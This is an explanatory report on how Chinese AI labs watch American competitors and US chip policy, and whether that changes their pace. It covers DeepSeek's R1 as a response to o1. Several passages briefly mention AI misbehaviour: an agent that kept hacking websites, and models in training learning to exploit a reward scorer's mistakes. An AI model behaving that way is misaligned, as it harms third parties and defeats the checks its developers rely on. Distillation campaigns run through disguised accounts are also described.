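# Does Attention to American AI Policy and Competitors Change the Pace of Chinese AI Labs?

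## Who the labs are and how attention to America could change their pace

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. The Chinese companies closely follow their American competitors' new models, research papers, products and hiring, as well as the US government's plans for chip policy. This practice is called competitive monitoring. Hardly anyone doubts that it happens, but analysts disagree about how it affects the pace of Chinese AI, and some think it has very little effect.

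The disagreement matters in practice because an official who wants to restrict chip sales, or an American company considering slowing its own research, has to guess how Chinese developers would respond. That guess depends on how much America influences those developers.

### The developers

The American field is small. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three companies that exist to build models (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and a few older technology firms that also build them, including Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. In his view, only Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it) and Google (Gemini) really compete at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time.

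*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) identifies more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. Eight developers matter most for this question, and four of them are young companies that do little besides AI.

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Its second funding round has brought in 105.5 billion yuan, according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, and one of the two lead investors is Tencent, a direct competitor. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, including Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training (Xinhua, *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities*, 2026). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the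 GLM models. MiniMax is another start-up. In mid-July 2026, one of its models was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to many companies' models (Gordon, *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, 2026).

The other four are large consumer companies. The Qwen team at Alibaba, the e-commerce group, launched its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026. Tencent (2026), which owns the messaging app WeChat, announced its Hy4 model on 4 November. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, builds models through a division called Seed. Meituan, best known for food delivery, already had a model on the leaderboard that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduced in December 2025. It followed in 2026 with LongCat-2.0, which it says it trained entirely on Chinese chips.

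Most of these companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. ByteDance is the main exception, and the practice is less settled than it was. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) reports that Alibaba withheld the model's weights, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships, though Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) adds that smaller versions are due soon. Four days after the Qwen4-Max launch, Tencent released the weights of Hy4, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Openness affects who learns from whom, because any rival in either country can study an open-weight model without permission.

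### Compute, export controls and the lag

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that a lab uses to train, test and run its models. The big American companies can buy far more of it than Chinese labs can. Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Money explains part of the difference in compute. Another part comes from export controls, which are United States rules that limit the sale or remote use of advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

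People usually describe the result as a lag, meaning how much later the best Chinese models reach the same level of ability as the best American ones. In April 2026, Chan estimated the lag at "several months or more", though other estimates differ a good deal.

A few dates fix the order of events:

- November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT, a month after Washington's first controls on AI chips.
- October 2023: Washington issues a second round of chip controls.
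- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, and Nvidia soon suffers the largest one-day loss in US stock market history.
- June 2026: Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, days after US officials briefly cut some foreign users off from Anthropic's best models.
- 16 July 2026: Moonshot launches Kimi K3, which comes close to Anthropic's Fable 5.
- 19 November 2026: a US rule takes effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

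The November rule, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described that month, deals with remote access. Chinese labs had been renting time abroad on chips that they could not import.

### What "pace" can mean

A lab's pace can mean how often it releases models, how fast its models improve, or how soon it pursues a direction that nobody else has tried. A fair amount of the confusion in this debate comes from treating these as a single quantity.

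Releases are the easiest measure of pace to count and probably the least informative. The dated list that DeepSeek (2025) keeps on its website has seven model releases in 2025, then none for almost five months, then a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. Releases became less frequent, but six of the seven in 2025 were updates to V3 or R1, while V4 was the first new numbered generation in sixteen months. A lab can raise its release count by shipping small revisions, and a long gap between releases may mean that it is working on something large.

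Ability is closer to what most people care about, but which model leads depends on the test. Alibaba's charts for Qwen4-Max, as Stan relays them, put the model at 75.7 on a coding test called DeepSWE v1.1, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 48.5, well behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and further behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. This one launch could therefore be used to argue either that Alibaba had passed Anthropic or that it was still behind. Neither score measures cost, which also improved. Qwen4-Max came out fifteen weeks after Qwen3.8-Max and has the same number of parameters, 2.4 trillion, but the average cost of a task on an internal Alibaba test fell from $4.43 to $1.67.

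Opening a new direction is the rarest kind of progress and the hardest to put a date on. Chan gives the example of DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method DeepSeek developed to cut the computing and memory a model needs to relate the parts of a long text to one another. Z.ai and other Chinese labs then adopted it. This could improve Z.ai's models, but Z.ai had not opened a new direction itself.

These measures can move in opposite directions. A lab that puts its best people on reproducing a rival's method will probably raise its test scores sooner, but it will have fewer people left to look for new methods. So attention to America can speed up a Chinese lab's gains in test scores and slow its work on new ideas in the same year.

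### Four routes from attention to pace

The easiest thing for a lab to learn from a rival is that something works. Chinese labs learned from ChatGPT that a large language model could attract a mass audience, and they did not have to bet on that themselves. Many also began by building on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and on its architecture, as Meinhardt and colleagues describe. Economists call this a spillover, meaning knowledge that one developer pays to discover and others use without paying the full cost. It should be worth most to a lab that is short of compute, since every failed experiment it can skip frees chips for other work. The risk is that all the labs end up exploring the same approaches.

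A lab can also learn from a rival through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. 杨 (2026), in *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力*, explains that the new model picks up the stronger one's reasoning steps directly and relies less on raw and curated data, which saves training time and compute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have documented large distillation campaigns against their models, and Anthropic attributed its cases to several Chinese labs. Chan takes the campaigns seriously but argues that distillation can improve a model only up to a point. A lab also needs access to the rival's model, often through accounts that hide who is using it, so attention alone is not enough.

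Rivalry can speed a lab up or slow it down by changing its motives and budget. After ChatGPT, Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, and labs rushed to build their own models. But a rival that is too far ahead might persuade a lab or its funders to give up on frontier models and do something cheaper. Chan describes a Chinese industry more interested in efficiency, adoption and robots than in artificial general intelligence, but he attributes this to limits on chips and capital and to Beijing's priorities, so it is weak evidence that a rival's lead discourages labs. Chinese labs also compete with each other. When DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash in September 2026, it reported better results than Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on several tests, and than Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller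 but faster AI model* (2026).

Finally, labs plan around the policy they expect. A company that foresees a chip ban can buy early, sign contracts for computing abroad, or rewrite its software for Chinese chips before it has to. Labs can also use policy news in their marketing. Gordon notes that Z.ai presented GLM-5.2 as an answer to the sudden American cut-off in June, with a post arguing that a handful of rules should not be able to withdraw frontier AI from people. Chinese labs also have to anticipate their own government's policy. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed that companies get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought the alarm overblown, since the draft promises automatic approval for open-source technology, but a lab would still have reason to consider the draft when deciding whether to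 publish its next model.

It is hard to tell from outside which route is affecting a lab, as ByteDance shows. At a staff meeting in July 2026, its founder, Zhang Yiming, said that the company would not use distillation as a shortcut, even if that left it behind its Chinese competitors. In *ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny*, Hess (2026) attributes this to caution about Washington, which is plausible for the owner of TikTok. The Chinese commentator 胡说成理 (2026) disagrees in *反蒸馏*, noting that the ban also covers Chinese open-weight models, which carry no such political risk, and that ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, has publicly denied acting under outside pressure. In *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, Stan (2026) dates the original ban to years before the American threats of sanctions.

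The denial is weak evidence, because ByteDance would have reason to issue it whether or not it was true. The 2023 date and the inclusion of Chinese models are stronger evidence, and they suggest that Zhang had a technical reason from the start, though he may have acquired political reasons since. Whatever the reason, the refusal seems to have hurt ByteDance. Its employees see the refusal as one reason why its language models trail those of other Chinese labs. 杨 reports that they argue about it again whenever a strong Chinese open-weight model comes out, so Chinese competition keeps reopening the question.

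### Attention and direct effect

A chip ban can slow a lab directly and also speed it up through attention. The lab slows because it cannot get the chips, even if its staff know nothing about the ban. But a lab that reads about the ban in advance may stockpile chips and, for a while, train models faster than it would have if no ban had been proposed.

In practice, the direct effects of the controls are hard to separate from the effects of attention to American policy. Chan argues that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term and have also stimulated China's effort to make its own chips. The slowing is a direct effect, but the chip effort reflects both today's shortage and the belief that it will get worse. Chinese labs' work on efficiency is also hard to attribute. Many of them use mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model runs for each piece of text, and a lab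 with too few chips would want such a design whether or not it followed American politics.

One way to separate the effect of attention from that of material changes is to imagine two labs with the same chips, money and staff, only one of which gets news from America. Any difference in their pace would be the effect of attention. Nobody can run that experiment, so the evidence has to come from cases where the news and the material change arrived at different times, or where one lab reacted and a similar one did not.

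Attention also differs from dependence, which is how much Chinese progress would change if American progress changed and all else stayed the same. A lab might include Claude in every chart it publishes and still carry on much as before if Anthropic closed. Another might rarely follow American news but build its whole product on a model it downloaded from Meta. Comparison charts and admiring interviews are evidence of attention, but they alone do not show dependence.

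### The main views

Some analysts think Chinese labs stay as close to American labs as they do mainly because they learn from them, by reading their work or training on their models' outputs. Critics of fast following reply that it keeps Chinese labs working in directions others have chosen, with few new ones of their own. A third group thinks the pace depends mostly on chips and capital, and that attention changes it only slightly. Others look first to competition within China, where Gul sees companies "competing as ferociously with one another as with their overseas rivals". Another view concerns motive, and holds that China races because America does and would slow down if America did.

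## What Chinese labs watch and what they say about American rivals

At the end of April 2026, a group of American and British writers and researchers began a nine-day tour of AI labs in several Chinese cities. Their published accounts are the best first-hand evidence of how closely Chinese developers follow American ones. Some further evidence comes from a leaked transcript of DeepSeek's founder talking to investors, and from the labs' release posts and job advertisements.

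### What visitors heard

Nathan Lambert, one of the travellers, trains open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. For *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, which he published on Interconnects in May, he talked to staff at Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba's Qwen team, Meituan, the electronics and car maker Xiaomi, the payments company Ant Group and Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.ai. Most of the developers he met were obsessed with Claude and how it had changed the way they build software, although it is officially unavailable in China. Some also used coding tools from Moonshot or Z.ai, but all of them mentioned Claude. Surprisingly few brought up OpenAI's competing tool, Codex, which was then spreading fast in the San Francisco Bay Area, so they were not simply copying Californian habits.

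Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* also describes meetings with technicians who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build their own models, including one who wrote his prompts in English. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, published before the trip, describes Chinese social media as full of posts about Claude. Some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI" because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports export controls, but programmers there like it anyway.

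Developers who use Claude every day know what Anthropic's public products can do without reading news about them. But if Claude helps them write code faster, they would get that benefit even if they had no interest in Anthropic. Claude's popularity is therefore strong evidence of familiarity with an American rival, but weak evidence about how attention affects a lab's pace.

The hosts also had reasons to impress their visitors. Lingua Sinica warns that its sources were "doing their best to make a favorable impression". In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, an interview for Shao, Lambert said that two to four communications or operations staff typically sat in on the meetings, and that the labs had agreed to meet because they want to win over Western audiences. The Beijing News quoted an anonymous host who called the tour a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models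 overseas. The same host thought that his side had more practical experience than the visitors, and that the only exceptions were top companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Lambert described an industry with little hostility between companies. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs replied in a comment under the article that the tribalism was real and that people probably had not wanted to show it to a visitor.

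This is a good reason to doubt the travellers' reports of harmony between Chinese labs. There is less reason to doubt what they report about Claude, because staff had little to gain from admitting, with the communications team listening, that they build their models with a competitor's product. Politeness to American guests may still have made their praise warmer. The travellers also attended many of the same meetings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had gone separately.

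### Daily reading, and a blind spot

In *Eight Days in China*, Matt White, a technology executive at the Linux Foundation, describes asking researchers how they keep up with American labs. Their answers hardly varied. They read X, formerly Twitter, for new papers and arguments about methods, and use Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, for models, datasets and test results. China blocks X, but every researcher White spoke to got around the block and read it daily.

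Kevin Xu, another of the travellers, also found researchers "terminally online". He writes in his newsletter, Interconnected (2026), that more than one lab had come to see academic conferences as a waste of time for finding ideas, because papers take too long to appear there.

Xu and White differ on who in the Chinese labs follows American research. White mostly credits researchers who studied in America or Britain and keep their labs connected to the rest of the field. Xu mostly met doctoral students in their mid-twenties who had never studied abroad but could discuss technical subjects in English fairly easily. He combines his conversations and names no lab, so it is hard to check his account against White's. If he is right, the labs would keep following American research even if far fewer Chinese students went to America.

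All this reading left at least one large gap in the researchers' knowledge. During one meeting, the visitors told their hosts roughly how many chips OpenAI has per researcher, and Xu writes that "their jaws literally dropped". The hosts had badly underestimated this number, which is one of the most important facts about a competitor. A lab that follows its rivals in public learns which methods work and how well the finished models score, but much less about what the models cost or how many experiments failed along the way.

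The gap could grow if American companies restrict access to their best models. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to a small group of organisations. ChinaTalk collected detailed Chinese reactions. One technology commentator noted that Mythos would cost more to use than Anthropic's previous best model, and took this as a sign that AI prices could rise as well as fall. Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for entrepreneurs, argued that if American companies stop selling their best models to the public, labs that trail them will be unable to distil those models and will find it harder even to learn how they work. These reactions come from journalists and commentators, so they show how closely the Chinese technology press follows Anthropic, but are only indirect evidence of what the labs do.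 Founder Park's argument is still a good one, because how much a lab can learn by monitoring its rivals depends on how much access those rivals allow.

### American models as the yardstick

When Chinese labs release a model, they regularly choose American competitors for their comparison charts. Alibaba compared Qwen4-Max with Claude Opus 5.5, and DeepSeek compared V4.1-Flash with models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2026, Moonshot went further and admitted that Kimi K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies seldom volunteer that a competitor is better, so this admission is more believable than most claims in release posts. It also shows which two models Moonshot was measuring itself against.

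Release posts are advertisements too. In April 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 58.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.3. White reports those scores and notes that GLM-5, the previous model, cost about a fifth as much as competing frontier models. A customer considering a switch from Claude wants to see that comparison, so Z.ai would have reason to publish it even if its researchers ignored Anthropic.

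Researchers' private remarks are better evidence of what they care about. One told Lingua Sinica that he and his colleagues judged new models through Western evaluators, including the testing company Artificial Analysis and Lambert's newsletter, because they considered Chinese benchmarks unreliable. White found that engineers were motivated by their place on public leaderboards, where their models appear beside American ones, although he thinks the comparison is broken. So Western organisations supply much of the scoring as well as the models to beat, and a lab that wants to climb those rankings will tend to work on whatever they measure.

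The labs borrow selectively from American work. One developer who was struggling to stop his company's agent from hacking websites had drawn on the work of METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. But technicians at Moonshot told visitors that safety research was "overrated" and that their company had too little compute to worry about superintelligence.

Chinese labs also watch each other. Every lab White visited cited DeepSeek's methods, and several had built them into their own training. They feared ByteDance more than any other competitor. Lambert heard labs discuss DeepSeek's V4, which had come out that week, in some technical detail. He told Shao that they test its new techniques on their own models and sometimes find that a technique does not help. DeepSeek publishes its methods and weights, so labs can study far more of its work than of Anthropic's.

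### Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors

On 20 May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors in the company's first outside funding round. Two months later, a Chinese transcript of the meeting spread online. According to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), the meeting lasted three hours and 44 minutes. Liang talked for about two and a half hours and then took questions.

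Neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed the text. The Chinese news site Huxiu published it in full with a warning that it had not heard the recording. Speech-recognition software had produced the transcript, AI had tidied it up without separating the speakers, and names and numbers might be wrong. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript either.

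There are still good reasons to think the leaked text is broadly genuine. An institution that invested in DeepSeek told 李 and 温 that the meeting took place in May and that the text was authentic. Fan and Li's sources said that Liang had paused his second funding round partly because he was frustrated by reports of his comments, which is easier to explain if he made them. And on 22 May, long before the leak, TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that he had told investors much the same thing. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle most kinds of mental work.) The text's general argument deserves more trust than any single phrase or figure in it.

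The versions in circulation differ, sometimes badly. An English version from the Chinese site 36Kr gives sums of money that are ten times too high. The Chinese text in 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* gives the funding round as just over 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion, which matches other reporting.

The lag is harder to pin down. 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) reports Liang saying DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind America, while Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives six to 18 months. The figures differ because Liang gave several in a single answer. In Koutian Wu's (2026) English translation, in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, he suggests 12 months, then 12 to 18, then six to 12, and finally two years. Wu sensibly concludes that nobody can take a precise figure from it.

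One garbled passage may refer directly to Anthropic. In the translation by The Lowdown, a business newsletter, an investor asks about a coding agent that could catch up with the "MILES/office level". Liang answers that the "office" target is fairly certain and that "MIS" is only a goal. The translators take the odd word to be the name of DeepSeek's own training software. But Anthropic's two strongest model lines at the time were Opus and Mythos, which speech-recognition software could easily have transcribed as "office" and "MIS". If so, Liang told investors that he expected to match Opus and only hoped to match Mythos.

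Liang's main target is clearer, and he defines it relative to America. In Wu's translation, he says DeepSeek has so far been a year or two behind with a twentieth of the compute, and he wants it to be six months behind, or even three, with a fraction of the compute. Wu takes "a fraction" to mean more than a twentieth, so the plan is to get more chips as well as use them better. Liang does not mention overtaking anyone in that passage.

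Liang blames nearly all of the gap on compute, but he is asking his audience for 50 billion yuan, so he has a strong reason to present the gap as something money can close.

In the same meeting, he repeatedly talks about restraint, telling the investors that the more restrained a company is, the more likely it is to succeed. DeepSeek will not make video or 3D generators, which he thinks have little to do with the main path to AGI. His staff rarely work overtime, partly because he believes good research needs a relaxed atmosphere. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he wants assigned work to fill no more than half of an employee's time, and he "doesn't sound like he is racing against time".

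His restraint is consistent with a three-month target because he gives up side products and some profit so that scarce chips and people can go to one goal. He also tells the investors that cost matters most in competition between labs and time comes second, but that arriving a few months earlier or later makes a difference. So he does care about speed, but the transcript counts against the idea that his lab works around the clock because of the latest news from California.

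Two of Liang's answers show that he follows American companies selectively. An investor pointed out that Anthropic was building products for finance and law, and asked whether DeepSeek would too. Liang said a general coding agent should come first. He was much keener to catch up in data labelling, in which people prepare and check the examples a model learns from. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had started earlier and with more money, while Chinese labs had been working at it seriously for only about half a year. He had assigned half of DeepSeek's core researchers to it.

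That is a large response to something that rivals do, though it leaves those researchers less time for new ideas.

Liang has also said on the record that news from America can discourage people. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that China lacked confidence in frontier research when ChatGPT appeared, and that many investors and large technology companies thought the gap was too wide and turned to applications instead. But ChatGPT also led to the founding of DeepSeek. An early employee told White that Liang's hedge fund had been looking for its next project for years, and started the company once ChatGPT made the case for large language models undeniable. Both accounts are recollections, and Liang, who took the risk himself, may exaggerate how timid others were.

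### What the labs are hiring for

Job advertisements are useful evidence because a lab writes them to recruit people, and a misleading one would attract the wrong applicants. For *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) of the research group Epoch AI collected advertisements from six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, ByteDance and Alibaba. They sorted the jobs by subject and compared some of the results with a snapshot of American labs' career pages from the same day, 23 June 2026.

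The start-ups were mostly hiring people to improve language models or build products on them. Of the six companies, all but MiniMax were hiring for coding or coding agents, a field in which their developers greatly admire Claude. ByteDance and Alibaba were also recruiting for robots and wearable devices.

The study came out a month before the leak, so it offers an independent check on Liang's claims. Five of the companies were hiring people to work on image or video generation. DeepSeek was the only one that wasn't, which matches what Liang had told his investors. Only one of DeepSeek's 47 advertisements was for a sales job. But it was also hiring for work on role-play or companion chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with doing nothing off the main path to AGI.

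Some of the labs want American customers as well as American methods. MiniMax had 16 job openings in San Francisco, and Z.ai was looking for people to sell to large companies in the United States. A lab that sells there has to know what Anthropic and OpenAI offer and charge.

The job advertisements cannot show where a lab got its goals. A lab that copied the idea of a coding agent from Anthropic would write much the same advertisement as one that thought of it independently. The advertisements also describe the people a company lacks, so they may give a poor picture of what its existing staff are doing.

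### Following Washington

There is less evidence that labs track American policy, perhaps because the visitors spent most of their time with researchers. Lambert found that many researchers dismissed business questions as somebody else's problem, and they may well leave American policy to their executives and lawyers too.

People in the industry follow the news. On 22 April, just before the tour, a US House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would restrict foreign companies from distilling American models. The people White talked to in China found this ironic because American businesses were adopting Chinese models that had benefited from distillation. That same week, Chinese regulators told Moonshot, ByteDance and others not to accept American investment without government approval. White writes that none of this changed his conversations with engineers.

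Some job advertisements look like preparation for tighter controls, though today's shortage of Nvidia chips would explain them just as well. ByteDance gave priority to applicants who had worked with chips from Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese suppliers. Z.ai, which the US government put on a trade blacklist in January 2025, boasted to applicants that it had trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips. Z.ai's post about the American cut-off, published with GLM-5.2 in June, is better evidence because it shows a lab reacting to a particular decision within days.

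### Mythos and DeepSeek's money

The clearest sign that watching America changed a Chinese lab's behaviour is DeepSeek's fundraising. Until 2026, the company had relied on Liang's personal wealth. On 26 June, The Information published *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*, in which three people familiar with Liang's thinking said that the Mythos preview had changed his mind about raising money. The dates are consistent with their account. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, and by 8 May The Information was reporting that Liang planned to raise up to 50 billion yuan and to contribute the largest share himself.

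Liang gave his investors another reason. According to 华尔街见闻's summary of the transcript, he said that the one thing he cannot compromise on is keeping his team together, and that the money was meant to do that. Both explanations could be true, since researchers may be quicker to leave a lab they think is falling behind. A founder might also prefer not to tell investors that a competitor had frightened him.

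But DeepSeek could not turn the money into computing power straight away. Liang told the same investors that chips were hard to find at a reasonable price, and that it would be a very good result if his buyers managed to spend 20 billion yuan in a year, less than half of what the round raised. There is little doubt that Chinese labs watch their American rivals closely, and in this case doing so probably helped change a very large decision. But this does not show that DeepSeek has released its models any sooner.

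## Following proven ideas: faster catch-up, fewer new directions

A lab that watches its rivals can hold off on a research direction until somebody else has shown that it works. Some argue that this habit speeds Chinese labs up, because they avoid pursuing ideas that fail. Others argue that it slows them down where speed matters most, because a lab that waits for proof is never first.

### What a follower saves

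Suppose a lab has five plausible ways to make a model better at reasoning, only one of them works, and each costs the same to test. If the lab tries them in random order, it will need three tests on average to find the one that works, while a lab that already knows which one works will need only one.

Followers usually know less than that. A rival's announcement may prove that one of the five ideas works without revealing which. The follower still has to search, but it knows it can succeed, so it has a reason to continue after three failures. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one lab has made a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and put their effort into reproducing it.

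Proof that an idea works also helps researchers persuade whoever controls the money and chips. ChinaTalk's translation of an interview with Liang Wenfeng, published by the Chinese site 36Kr in July 2024, includes a remark by an AI researcher about redesigning attention, the part of a model that relates the words in a text to one another. He said that most companies would reject such an idea as soon as it came up for a decision, because people lacked the confidence to try it. A manager needs much less confidence to approve an idea after seeing it work in a competitor's model.

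A lab that follows a proven idea still has to implement it, which takes experiments to find out what suits its own model and data, engineers who can keep hundreds of chips working together, and the chips themselves. Liang told his interviewer that technology has no secrets, "but replication requires time and cost."

### From o1 to R1 in 130 days

The best-documented case began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Moonshot described a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, two days after R1.

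*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), an OpenAI announcement, reported that the company's new model solved 74% of the problems on average on AIME, an exam for America's best high-school mathematicians. Its previous model, GPT-4o, had solved 12%. OpenAI attributed the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It applied this training to the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. OpenAI also published graphs showing that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. The graphs were probably more useful than the scores to a lab with few chips, because they showed where extra computing power would improve results.

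OpenAI's announcement of o1 did not say how the company had rewarded the model during training, which problems it had used or how large the model was. OpenAI showed o1's full reasoning on a few sample problems but otherwise gave users only a summary, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the rest. It still charged developers for the hidden reasoning, which Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

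So DeepSeek knew roughly where to look but had to find the method itself. An expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes several failures along the way. The team started with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which didn't improve on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The training worked only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

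The team also tried a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a model's reasoning. They found it hard to define a step and harder to judge whether one was correct, and a model in training tends to learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. They also tried tree search, the technique behind AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. A sentence can continue in vastly more ways than a Go position, and the search tended to get stuck on mediocre answers.

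DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The company gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct final answers in the right format.

To turn the rewards into learning, DeepSeek used its own algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The older standard method trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO does without it. The model answers each question 16 times, and the algorithm compares every answer with the rest of the group:

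advantage = (answer's reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the average score is 0.25. A correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones. When all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

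During this training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its output mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added further stages of training to produce R1. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for the full version of o1. It scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5% against 75.7%. Guo and colleagues took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because the model was difficult to use from mainland China.

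The two main training runs took 198 hours and about 80 hours on 512 chips, or less than 12 days in total. DeepSeek estimates that these runs and the preparation of some training data cost $294,000, assuming that a chip rents for $2 an hour. That estimate excludes the base model on which R1 was built, the failed attempts and the staff. Most of the 130 days were therefore spent on work other than the two main runs, and a follower can't skip that work just because it knows the goal is reachable.

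### How much DeepSeek owed to o1

DeepSeek was already heading in the same direction, so this case does not look like pure imitation. It had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. In the July interview, two months before OpenAI announced o1, Liang called mathematics and code natural testing grounds for AGI because they are closed systems with checkable answers, in which a model could teach itself to a high level. DeepSeek later trained R1 in much the same way.

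Guo and colleagues also tested whether their method worked only because o1's reasoning had leaked into the training data. They applied it to a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. This shows that the method works without examples from o1, but not that DeepSeek would have committed to it as early or as heavily if OpenAI had said nothing about o1.

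Moonshot's timing suggests that o1 did matter. Kimi k1.5 also used neither tree search nor process reward models, so two Chinese labs arrived at much the same simple recipe in the same week. They could have done so by reading the same research papers, but a response to o1, which OpenAI had introduced four months earlier, more likely explains the timing.

Moonshot's independent decision to focus on long texts had also prepared it to follow quickly. *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin* describes his conviction that models had to handle very long texts, which was already visible in the company's first product in October 2023. A model that reasons for thousands of words needs that ability, and Moonshot made it central to k1.5.

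The 130 days are a fair measure of how fast DeepSeek could respond to an announcement, but they understate how far behind it was, because OpenAI must have finished o1 some time before announcing it. In Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*, Lambert adds that Chinese labs release finished models much faster than American labs do, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. American labs can follow as well. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's method about two weeks after the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic, which had more chips, followed roughly nine times as fast as DeepSeek.

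### Can spillovers make up for a lack of chips?

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether labs outspent this heavily could make up the difference by being more efficient, including by copying what richer labs had discovered.

It treats such spillovers as a serious possibility. Besides R1, its main example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, when only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design was public. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and may have needed about half the compute. Epoch estimates that R1 took a tenth of o1's compute, although its figure for o1 is largely a guess.

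But Epoch doubts that copying is enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage, first because the effect seems too small. In one economic study, a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology was associated with a 2–3% rise in a company's own market value. Epoch admits that this isn't directly comparable, and market value is a poor guide to how many months a lab saves, since investors value much besides speed.

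A better objection is that catching up takes time. Even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it, which Epoch supposes might take three months, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. The wait can be much shorter if the lab already has a strong base model, as DeepSeek did when it made R1 and needed less than 12 days to add reasoning. When the new idea concerns the base model, the follower has to train a new one, and three months is more realistic.

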